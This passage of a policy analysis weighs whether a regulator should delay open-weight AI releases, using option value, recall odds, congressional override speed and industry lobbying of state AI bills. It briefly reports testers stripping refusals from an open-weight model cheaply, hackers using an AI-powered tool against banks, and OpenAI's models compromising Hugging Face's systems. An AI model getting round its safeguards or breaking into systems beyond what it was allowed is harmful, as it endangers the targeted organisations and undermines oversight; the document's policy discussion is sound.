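The House committees' report concerns American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to its foreword, a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which makes the copies hard to trace. The foreword says that replacing AI models "can take months of work", and that removing telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE takes several years and costs taxpayers billions. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) applies the telecoms figures to AI models in its summary of the report.

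*Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a similar estimate from DoorDash, a food delivery company that the committees examined. DoorDash said that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately.

These estimates describe a company that wants to obey the law. A ban could make DoorDash switch within months, which would help if the danger came from its own use of the model. But the ban would do nothing about a criminal's copy on a private computer. An attack on South Korea in the autumn of 2026 suggests how such copies could be used. Hackers breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House report cites public accounts that the hackers used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese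 developer that publishes its weights.

Users can remove the refusals that a developer builds into a model before publishing its weights. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Bot Mutiny reports that testers cut the share of requests that Zhipu's model refused from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, for an estimated $4,400. Zhipu could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to use it.

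Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, but five months later anyone could download a model of similar ability. So if the board blocked the release of one company's weights, it might delay criminals by only a few months. That delay could still be valuable if defenders repaired enough flaws in the meantime, as the Glasswing partners tried to do.

Some honest users choose open weights because neither a developer nor a government can take them away. A hospital that ran its own copy of a model on June 12 would have kept it running whatever the Commerce Department decided about Fable. The same permanence means that a mistaken decision to allow a release cannot be corrected.

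### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. If society preserves the area this year, it can still develop it next year, but once it develops the area, it can no longer preserve it.

Arrow and Fisher showed that developing a natural area irreversibly gives up the chance to make a better decision later with more information. This chance has a value, called option value, even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks. To justify developing now, the expected benefits must therefore exceed the expected costs by at least this value.

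Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that has no other use, costs nothing to run and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent.

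If the firm builds now, it can expect an average price of $200 every year. That income is worth $2,200 today, so the expected profit is $600. If the firm waits a year, it can see whether the price rises and build only if it does. Its profit would then be worth about $1,545 in today's money, and since the price rises half the time, waiting is worth about $773. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable.

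The result depends on the factory having no other use. If the firm could sell it next year for what it paid, it would do better to build now and sell the factory if the price fell. A developer that can withdraw a model is in much the same position.

### What the board should do

The following example applies this reasoning to the board, with invented figures. A model is safe with probability 0.9, in which case releasing it is worth 100. If it is unsafe, releasing it costs 600. The board could wait for one period, learn the truth and then permit only a safe model. Waiting would reduce the value of a safe model by 10. The board has three choices:

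- Let the developer publish the weights now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30.
- Wait, then permit the release only if the model is safe: 0.9 × (100 − 10) = 81.
- Let the developer offer the model through its own servers now, where a recall would limit the loss to 50: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85.

Publishing the weights now has an expected benefit of 90 and an expected loss of 60. It would do more good than harm on average, so it would pass the FRONTIER Act's test if an assessor multiplied probability by magnitude. But publishing now is worth 51 less than waiting, which the test doesn't take into account.

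Whether the developer can recall the model affects whether it should release the model now or wait. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can recall it later, so releasing now is slightly better than waiting, even though the model is just as likely to be unsafe as one that can't be recalled.

Reversibility also affects how much it matters whose estimate of the danger the board accepts. Suppose the developer puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 1 percent, and the board's engineers put it at 10 percent.

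| Choice | Value if the developer is right (1%) | Value if the engineers are right (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 93 | 30 |
| Offer through servers now | 98.5 | 85 |
| Wait | 89.1 | 81 |

If the developer wants to keep the model on its servers, the board should allow it whether the developer's estimate or the engineers' is right, so it can accept the developer's figure without finding out which is correct. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the board should approve only if the developer's estimate is right, and wait if the engineers' is.

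Waiting is generally better than publishing the weights when the chance of danger is above about 1.6 percent. For a release through servers, the threshold is about 17 percent. So a developer who wants an irreversible release has to be right about a much smaller probability, and small probabilities are hard to estimate. Testing a model on forty simulated networks can show that it is fairly good at breaking in, but can't show whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 3 percent.

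### Will anyone actually recall the model?

A release through servers is worth 85 only if the developer always recalls an unsafe model in time. If recall sometimes fails, and each failure leads to the full loss of 600, the release is worth 30 + 55r, where r is the probability of a timely recall. Waiting is worth 81, so the release is better only if r is above about 93 percent.

A developer's claim that it can recall a model is a safety claim, and the board should check it as carefully as the test results. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in about 24 hours once it had decided to. But before a recall can start, someone has to notice the harm and trace it to the model, and the developer has to be willing to act.

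The developer may be unwilling to recall a release. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to pull Fable when the government asked. Anthropic may have been right, but a board that had approved the release because it could be recalled would have found that Anthropic disagreed about when to recall it. A board can rely on recall much more confidently if it has the legal power to order one itself.

### When blocking does lasting harm

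In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein used option theory to argue that regulators should be willing to accept some losses now to keep the option of preventing a possible irreversible harm later, when they don't know how likely or how large that harm is. He called this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. It would support the board in delaying an open-weight release if the losses from the delay were reasonable.

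Sunstein also saw that people can use irreversibility to justify too much. Every death is irreversible, and so is any money a company has spent to comply with a rule. Precautions can therefore cause irreversible losses too, and a regulator that counts only the losses from going ahead will be too cautious.

Suppose a model would help researchers finish a new medicine six months sooner, and the medicine would save 10,000 lives a year. If a regulator blocked the model for six months, about 5,000 people would die whom the medicine would have saved, and approving the model later would not bring them back. Fewer would die if researchers could do the same work with another model.

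A block can also prevent defensive work. If the government had stopped all use of Mythos Preview in April, the Glasswing partners would not have used it to find those 10,000 flaws, and many of the flaws might still have been there when Zhipu published its model in September. Anthropic secured much of the benefit by giving the model only to selected partners. Smaller organisations that weren't among the partners had to wait, and they probably had the fewest security engineers.

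Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. The FAA banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, when sonic booms were a serious nuisance. It was still in force in June 2025, when President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it. For half a century, manufacturers had little reason to develop quieter supersonic airliners, because the planes could not be flown on the most profitable domestic routes. Repealing the ban does not recover the aircraft that engineers might have designed in that time.

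The International Center for Law and Economics, which publishes Truth on the Market, favours regulatory forbearance for AI, meaning that agencies would rely mainly on existing law and hold off on new rules until they have evidence of harms that existing law cannot handle. Option value gives this view some support. Once a rule is in place, companies spend money complying with it and some groups gain a reason to defend it, so an agency that waits can avoid being stuck with a bad rule and write a better one later.

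But holding off keeps the regulator's options open only if it can still act when the evidence arrives. It usually can when the model runs on the developer's servers. If the regulator holds off while a developer publishes dangerous weights, later evidence may help it write a good rule for the next model but will come too late for this one.

The harm from a block grows for as long as the block lasts, but the board can end the block on any day. Once the weights are public, the board can no longer affect how much harm they do. This difference favours a short delay over immediate publication, but it does not justify a long one. In the example, waiting is better than publishing the weights as long as the delay loses less than two-thirds of a safe model's value. A delay could lose that much if most of the benefit came early, as it might with a model that could help during an epidemic.

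### Waiting to learn something

The example assumed that the board learns the truth by waiting. Suppose instead that waiting gives it only a probability d of detecting an unsafe model, and that its test never flags a safe one. Waiting is then worth 21 + 60d. If the board learns nothing, waiting is worth 21, which is less than the 30 from publishing the weights now. Waiting is better once d exceeds 15 percent, so even a fairly poor test can justify a delay when nobody can reverse the release.

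No test would justify the same delay for a release through servers. Even if the board detected every unsafe model, waiting would be worth 81, compared with 85 for releasing the model now and recalling it if necessary.

A developer can therefore reasonably ask the board what it expects to learn during a delay. If the file sits in a queue for three months because nobody is free to read it, the public waits longer for the model's benefits and learns nothing. In our invented example, the board could answer that it wants to rerun the test with a full day on each network instead of two hours, and that it will object if the model breaks into 20 or more networks.

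Some problems appear only when people use a model. OpenAI concluded after the GPT-4o episode that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtler faults. A regulator may learn more about such faults from a limited release than from another month of laboratory testing. But OpenAI had given the update to a small group of users before the full release and looked at whether they liked the model. They did, so OpenAI became more confident in an update that it withdrew three days after completing the rollout.

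## Can legislatures correct mistakes fast enough?

A developer can recall a model within days if it agrees the release was a mistake. If it disagrees, and the board cannot order a recall or stands by its approval, anyone who wants the decision changed may have to persuade the legislature. How long that takes largely determines Tp, the number of months a wrongful permission lasts.

### From mistake to statute

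Several things have to happen before a statute corrects a regulator:

1. Somebody notices the harm and connects it with the regulator's decision.
2. Legislators decide that the problem deserves some of their time.
3. Somebody drafts a bill, and a committee amends and approves it.
4. Both chambers pass the same text.
5. The president signs it.
6. The law takes effect, often after an agency has written detailed rules.

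Secrecy can make a legislature take much longer to correct a mistake. In May 2006, a US court that meets in secret began ordering telephone companies to give the National Security Agency their customers' call records in bulk. Some members of Congress knew but could not discuss it publicly. Most Americans found out seven years later, in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published one of the orders. In June 2015, President Obama signed a law that ended the bulk collection that November, more than nine years after it began.

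Companies also keep much of the evidence about AI risk private. Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment, and some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. A senator who read the published version would learn METR's conclusions but could not check most of the reasoning behind them.

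A congressional committee has to know what went wrong before it can write a rule against it, and the people who know best work for the developer. This slows the committee's work as well as the detection of mistakes. The committee can demand documents, but it has to know which ones to ask for. An agency that later writes the detailed rules has the same difficulty. Floor votes and the president's signature depend much less on technical evidence.

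### How quickly Congress overrides the Supreme Court

The best data on legislative correction come from studies of how Congress responds to courts. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, looked for statutes that changed the Supreme Court's reading of an earlier statute. They counted a statute as an override if it completely rejected the Court's rule, would have changed the result of the case, or would change the results of later cases. They left out responses to constitutional rulings.

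They searched congressional committee reports, then used Westlaw, a legal database that flags rulings a statute may have replaced, to check the history of every Supreme Court decision from 1964 to 2010. About half of the flagged rulings had not been overridden. In total, they found 286 overrides of 275 decisions.

| Period | Overrides | Median years from decision to override |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 68 | 3.81 |
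| 1980s | 75 | 4.44 |
| 1990s | 104 | 4.69 |
| 2000s | 28 | 7.84 |
| Whole study | 286 | 4.64 |

Overrides peaked between 1991 and early 1999, when four Congresses overrode 86 decisions. The number fell sharply after 1998, although every later Congress in the study overrode at least three. Westlaw can take years to flag an override, so the study probably missed some recent ones, but Christiansen and Eskridge concluded that this could not explain the drop.

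The medians make Congress look faster than it is because they leave out every ruling that Congress disliked but never overrode. They also include many routine updates of old law that nobody was in a hurry to make, which makes Congress look slower. The closest match to correcting a regulator's mistake is an override in which Congress mainly wanted to correct what it saw as a bad interpretation, and the median for those was just under two and a half years.

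By the earlier inequality, such a delay lowers the risk at which the board should block a model. This assumes the same monthly harm and benefit as before, and that a blocked developer can still get relief in six months. If a wrongful permission lasts 30 months, the board should block any model with more than about a 3 percent chance of being unsafe. If it lasts 4.64 years, the threshold falls below 2 percent.

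### Why overrides became rarer

*End of the Dialogue* (Hasen, 2013) had already reported a steep decline in overrides. According to Hasen's summary in SCOTUSblog's *Scholarship highlight*, Congress overrode about 12 decisions per two-year term between 1975 and 1990, but only 2.8 between 2001 and 2012. He attributed the decline to political polarisation, with the two parties agreeing on fewer corrections as moderates left Congress. The remaining overrides tended to come when one party had nearly full control of Congress and the presidency.

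Christiansen and Eskridge objected that polarisation was already rising in the 1990s, when overrides peaked. They put more weight on a change in Congress's agenda. After 2001 it spent more time on terrorism, taxes, health care and trade, and less on the kinds of statute that courts interpret most. They also considered whether the judiciary committees had become less productive after President Clinton's impeachment, but the number of bills those committees produced did not fit that explanation.

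The two sides counted different things. Election Law Blog quotes an analysis that found 46 overrides since 1991 in Hasen's data and 120 in Christiansen and Eskridge's. James Buatti and Hasen defended the smaller count in 2015, arguing that researchers should focus on overrides in which Congress knowingly responded to the Court. Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo replied in *The Conscious Congress* that the important question is whose rule becomes law, and that a bill's sponsor might avoid mentioning the Court for political reasons. They accepted that polarisation had probably played a part, especially since 2010.

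Hasen's narrower count is more useful for the argument about regulators. Someone who defers because Congress will correct mistakes is relying on Congress to notice them, and a statute that happens to replace an old ruling is weak evidence that Congress noticed a mistake. The choice of count matters less for recent years because both show a large fall.

Frost, in *Academic highlight*, thought the main remaining disagreement was whether the decline in overrides would last. Christiansen and Eskridge expected a recovery. But they wrote that the decline was more likely to be a long-term trend if Congress did not override *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013) within the decade, and Congress did not. In that case, the Court had narrowed protection against harassment at work.

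More recent evidence is patchier. Roll Call's *In Congress, a bipartisan annoyance with the Supreme Court* (2026) dates the last direct legislative response to a Supreme Court ruling to 2009. That is probably too strict, because in December 2022 Congress gave pregnant workers a right to reasonable adjustments at work, which a March 2015 ruling had left many of them struggling to get. That correction took nearly eight years. Roll Call also describes a failure to correct patent law, a field with little party conflict. The Court began narrowing what inventors can patent in 2010, and members of both parties have repeatedly introduced bills to change the rules, but all have stalled.

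### What regulators contribute to corrections

Federal agencies were involved in 70 percent of the overrides that Christiansen and Eskridge studied, and the agency's view prevailed in three-quarters of those. Agencies told Congress about problems, helped its staff draft bills and lobbied for them. Congress was also more likely to override a ruling if the Court had rejected an agency's interpretation.

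A regulator that defers is less able to play this role. If the board approved a model after checking only that the developer had followed its own procedures, it may not know why the model later proved dangerous. Congress would also be correcting the board's own decision, so the board's head may be slow to admit that anything went wrong. Heavy deference therefore makes legislative correction less likely, even though the argument for deference relies on it.

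### Differences between courts and regulators

The speed at which Congress overrides Supreme Court rulings is only a rough guide to how fast it would correct a safety regulator. The Court publishes its reasons, and often a dissent, on the day it rules, so Congress knows at once what it might want to change. But a mistaken approval of an AI model may go unnoticed for months. Measuring the delay in the phone records case from June 2013, when the collection became public, gives two years and leaves out the seven years before that.

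Congress can also correct a regulator without passing a statute. It can hold a hearing, threaten the agency's budget or complain, and the agency may change its decision. Override studies would not count these corrections, so they may make Congress look less effective than it is. Christiansen and Eskridge found surprisingly few overrides in telecommunications, energy and pensions, where agencies make many of the important decisions. Either Congress seldom corrected those decisions, or it did so in ways the study was not designed to find.

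A new statute may take time to change what officials do. *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides* reports that courts often keep relying on precedents that Congress has overridden. A single agency would probably adjust faster than hundreds of judges, especially if the statute gave it a deadline.

### The Congressional Review Act

Congress has a faster procedure for cancelling new agency rules. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must report each final rule to Congress, and members then have 60 days to introduce a resolution against it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so a simple majority can pass it. If the president signs it, the rule is void and the agency may not issue a "substantially similar" one. A new Congress can also reconsider rules that agencies issued near the end of the previous session.

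Congress first used the Congressional Review Act to cancel a rule in 2001. It cancelled 16 more in 2017 and 2018, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) puts the total at 42 by December 11, 2025. Sixteen of the first 31 laws passed by the Congress that began in January 2025 cancelled Biden administration rules, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Half of 2025’s public laws are Biden rule killers*. In February 2026, Brugger's *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* reported that efforts to expand the Act's use showed no sign of slowing.

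Every successful round of repeals followed a change of party in the White House. Presidents usually defend their own agencies' rules but have little reason to protect the previous administration's. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 17 vetoed resolutions. So even this fast procedure can leave an unpopular rule in force for most of a presidential term.

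Congress has no equivalent procedure for adding a rule that an agency should have written. Suppose the board tells all developers that it will reject any model that breaks into more than 10 of the 40 networks. If Congress thinks this is too strict, it can cancel the rule with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature. But if the board never sets a cutoff, Congress would have to set one through an ordinary bill, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate.

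Congress can sometimes use the Act to make the law stricter. One of the 2021 resolutions cancelled a rule that had loosened limits on methane from oil and gas production. Similarly, if the board raised an existing cutoff from 10 to 20, Congress could cancel the change and restore the cutoff of 10, but it could not use the Act to set the cutoff at 5.

As written, the Act also excludes rules aimed at a particular company, so it should not cover a decision to approve or block one model. But The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) argues that Republicans in Congress used the Act in 2025 against agency actions it does not cover. If that continues, developers may gain a fast way to challenge decisions to block their models. People harmed by a wrongly permitted model would gain much less, because cancelling an approval helps only if the law forbids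 releasing a model without one.

Cancelling a rule can itself be a mistake that is hard to correct. If Congress cancelled a good safety rule, the board could not issue a similar one until Congress passed another law allowing it.

### The federal AI bills of 2026

Congress has been working on AI safety for much of 2026 but has produced little. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in early June, under which federal law would displace state laws for three years. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, was drawn from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act.

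Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills by mid-September to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. House committees had approved some of them. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17.

The Senate has moved no faster. A committee cancelled a planned markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, and Senator Warner's attempt in September to skip the usual steps failed. By early December, neither the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was still revising in November, nor the draft senators were negotiating had become law.

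Time is short because this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse, along with any committee approval. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but the committees will have to start over. Party control is also due to change in January after the Democrats' midterm gains, so new chairs will decide which bills come first. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act's bipartisan sponsorship may help it survive the change in control.

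A correction may take less time than these bills suggest. The bills would create a new system of oversight, and legislators disagree about almost every part of it. Lowering one number in an existing law would be simpler. But a bill to do that would still need time in committee and on the floor, and a company that preferred the old number could lobby against it.

### How far AI advances in the meantime

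*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to compare these delays with progress in AI. The researchers work at METR, which measures a model's "time horizon", meaning how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November they estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly in software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

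At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. The table applies this formula to some of the delays already described and to the gap between two California AI safety bills. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
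|---|---|---|---|
| First FRONTIER draft to early December 2026 | 6 | 1.7 | 3 times |
| SB 1047 veto to SB 53 taking effect | 15 | 4.2 | 18 times |
| One two-year Congress | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |
| Typical override of a "bad interpretation" | 30 | 8.3 | 320 times |
| Preemption period in the June House draft | 36 | 10 | 1,000 times |

The California figure may be too high, because progress was probably slower at the start of that period. METR's first estimate, published in March 2025, was a doubling time of about seven months, which would mean growth of about 4.4 times over that period. The figures for future periods assume the present trend continues, which is uncertain.

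The 3.6-month estimate seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. If it were 10 percent longer or shorter, time horizons would grow about 67-fold or 170-fold over a two-year Congress. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3. But at the current pace they grow by that much in about four months, so the error would matter little to a legislature that needs years to act. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might affect the doubling time.

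AI does not necessarily become 100 times as dangerous during one Congress, because risk also depends on who can use a model, how well its safeguards work and how well other people defend themselves. A model that completes a task half the time may be useless to a hospital that needs it to work every time. Progress may also be slower outside programming and mathematics. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in those two fields, where computers can easily check the answers.

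Breaking into a network resembles METR's tasks more than most dangerous activities do. It is largely software work, and attackers can tell whether they succeeded and can often try again if they fail. The trend is therefore better evidence about the risk in the board's example than about the risk of, say, large-scale political manipulation.

A slow correction may also arrive after the problem has changed. Suppose Congress takes two years to lower the board's cutoff from 20 networks to 10. By then, ordinary models might break into all 40. The new cutoff would block nearly every model, including those the board considers safe because their developers have added good safeguards. It would barely help the board separate safe models from dangerous ones, and Congress would need to start on another bill.

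### Laws passed within weeks

Legislatures can act much faster after a shock. On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, using semi-automatic weapons. Parliament voted 119 to 1 to ban most such weapons, and the ban took effect on April 12, four weeks after the attack. A government-commissioned review had already recommended tighter gun controls in 1997.

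The United States changed its airport security almost as quickly after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Airlines had been responsible for screening passengers under FAA rules, and they mostly hired private companies to do it. On November 19, just 69 days after the attacks, President Bush signed a law that gave the job to a new federal agency. Congress's auditors had warned in June 2000 that poorly paid, inexperienced screeners were missing dangerous objects. Better screeners might not have stopped the hijackers, because the rules allowed passengers to carry short knives.

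In both countries, officials had described the weakness before the attack. Legislators could have known about it, but the deaths gave them a reason to act. The new laws may have prevented further attacks, so a legislature that responds this quickly does protect people from harm that would otherwise be repeated. But it doesn't prevent the first disaster, and it would do much less to prevent a second if the cause were an AI model whose weights anyone could download.

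Congress can occasionally move even faster, without a disaster to prompt it. On September 23, 2003, a federal judge ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had no authority to run its new national "do not call" list, on which people had registered about 50 million telephone numbers to stop unwanted sales calls. Both chambers voted two days later to give the commission that authority, and President Bush signed the law on September 29.

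That correction needed only a very short statute, and almost everybody wanted it. Wrongly blocking a popular AI model might prompt a similar response, because millions of users would notice at once. Thousands of small break-ins at different companies would be less likely to prompt one, especially if nobody could show which model the criminals had used. Even a prominent incident may not lead to quick legislation. Five months after OpenAI's models compromised Hugging Face's systems, Congress had enacted neither of the two main federal proposals.

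Laws written in a hurry can also contain mistakes. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the September 11 attacks, and the government later relied on one of its provisions to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress did not end that practice until more than 13 years after it passed the Act.

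## Can legislatures correct mistakes against organised industry opposition?

A legislature that could act within weeks may still fail to correct a mistake if the companies that profit from it are better organised than the people it harms. Elhauge's advice to judges depends on some groups winning corrections more easily than others, but he offered no evidence of how large the difference is. The AI bills of the past two years provide some evidence of its size.

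### Why a few companies organise more easily than the public

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily than large ones. A change in the law benefits every member of a large group, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so members can leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the change to justify paying for the whole campaign.

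Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrongful block costs each of five developers $400 million, and a wrongful permission costs each of 340 million Americans $10 in expected harm. The public loses more in total, $3.4 billion compared with $2 billion. Suppose that in either case a $10 million campaign would raise the chance of a correction by ten percentage points. The campaign would be worth $40 million to each developer, so any one of them would fund it alone if the others contributed nothing. Each member of the public would gain only $1 from it. Three cents from everybody would cover the cost, but each person does slightly better by keeping the money and hoping that others pay.

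The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation that helps them, and that politicians supply it in return for votes and money. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their short-distance freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found that limits tended to be higher where farmers had more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks.

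If the theory holds for AI, legislatures would correct wrongful blocks sooner than wrongful permissions, so Tb would be smaller than Tp in the earlier inequality. With the figures used there, if a wrongful block lasted six months and organised opposition extended a wrongful permission from 24 months to 48, the threshold for blocking a model would fall from 4 percent to 2 percent.

The prediction would look wrong if legislators tightened safety laws over the industry's united objections without waiting for a disaster, or if well-funded attempts to loosen those laws kept failing. It would also be much weaker if developers disagreed so much that their lobbying cancelled out.

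Nobody can test this prediction directly yet, because no American regulator has had a clear statutory power to approve or block a model. The closest thing to a block, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, ended after 18 days, while Congress had passed no major safety law five months after the Hugging Face incident. Both cases fit the prediction, but an agency can lift its own order far more easily than a legislature can write a law, so the changes that legislators made to safety bills are a better test.

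### What the state bills lost

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to CSIS, it would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have placed duties on outside auditors and required companies that rent out computing clusters to identify their customers. Under such a law, California's attorney general could have argued in court that a cutoff of 20 networks was unreasonable, an argument the state's present law does not allow.

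Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is well documented. In July 2024 the company published a letter asking the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to drop a proposed state agency and focus on penalties after a disaster instead of letting officials enforce precautions beforehand. Wiener amended the bill in August, removing the agency and most of the power to sue before harm occurred, and said he had addressed Anthropic's core concerns. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

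OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, but so did some prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. The companies complained about cost, but Newsom argued in his veto message that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

An early version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, partly addressed this objection. According to CSIS, it would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature dropped that clause and Newsom signed the bill anyway, so his published objection seems unlikely to be the whole reason for the veto. Judging by what he signed, SB 53's lighter burden on developers probably mattered too.

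The veto also shows that it is much easier to stop a law than to pass one. Opponents who fail to defeat a bill in California's 120-member legislature can still persuade the governor to veto it. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not done so for more than four decades.

New York's RAISE Act lost more before it became law. CSIS reports that the first version protected whistleblowers and required outside evaluation, which met "fierce opposition". The final law contains neither provision. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the largest fine to $3 million.

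SB 53 gained an outside audit requirement in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote. CSIS says industry opposition makes such requirements fragile, but names no company that asked for this one to be removed. Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315 in 2026, and a Michigan bill at an earlier stage also contains one.

| Change | Who asked for it | Evidence of industry influence |
|---|---|---|
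| SB 1047 loses its new agency and most enforcement before harm | Anthropic, in a public letter | Documented |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta and some members of Congress opposed the bill | Opposition documented, effect inferred |
| RAISE loses outside evaluation | Opponents whom CSIS does not name | Inferred |
| RAISE loses its whistleblower protections | Unclear | Inferred, weakly |
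| RAISE loses its ban on unreasonably risky releases and most of its fines | Governor Hochul | Governor's role documented, industry's inferred |
| SB 53 loses its outside audit | Opponents whom CSIS does not name | Inferred |
| Illinois SB 315 keeps its outside audit | Unclear | None needed to explain it |

Every change in the table except Illinois's weakened the law. But legislators often ask for more than they expect to get, so most ambitious bills lose something, whoever opposes them. The laws that passed also matter in judging the industry's power. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, no American state had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and two years later three had passed one.

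The contents of those laws are more revealing. CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. The leading companies already wrote safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one required little extra work. A duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model would have let someone outside the companies overrule their decisions, and both California and New York dropped it. The theory predicts this pattern, but cautious legislators might also have copied methods that companies had already tried.

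### Preemption and the loss of a second corrector

If Congress does not correct a mistake, a state may. A state cannot repeal a federal decision, but a developer that must meet California's rules may find it simplest to change its model everywhere.

Suppose that Congress has a 20 percent chance of correcting a wrongful permission within two years, and that a large state independently has a 50 percent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. If federal law preempts (displaces) state law, the chance falls to 20 percent. Companies may therefore gain more from a single preemption law than from years of lobbying state legislatures against individual corrections.

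Federal preemption of state AI laws also has a legitimate purpose. Following fifty sets of rules costs more than following one, and one large state could wrongly block a model that the rest of the country wants.

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the *New York Times*, and 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, despite the companies' lobbying and although the president's party controlled both chambers.

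In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to CSIS, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national standard that would displace existing and future state laws.

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 was narrower. Roll Call reported that for three years it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. According to a document from Trahan's office, the displaced laws would have included, among others, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and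 Illinois, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version.

Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group ARI, objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a "federal ceiling". ARI had already begun an advertising campaign in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Groups like ARI should be scarce under Olson's theory, but a few donors can fund one, and ARI had only a handful of legislators to persuade.

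Proposals in November 2026 would instead have kept stricter state laws in force. If federal law set the board's cutoff of 20 networks as a minimum standard, a state could lower the cutoff to 10 but could not raise it to 30. States could then correct a wrongful permission but not a wrongful block. That would partly offset organised companies' advantage in Congress, but it would also let one overcautious state affect everybody.

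### The EU's postponement of its AI Act

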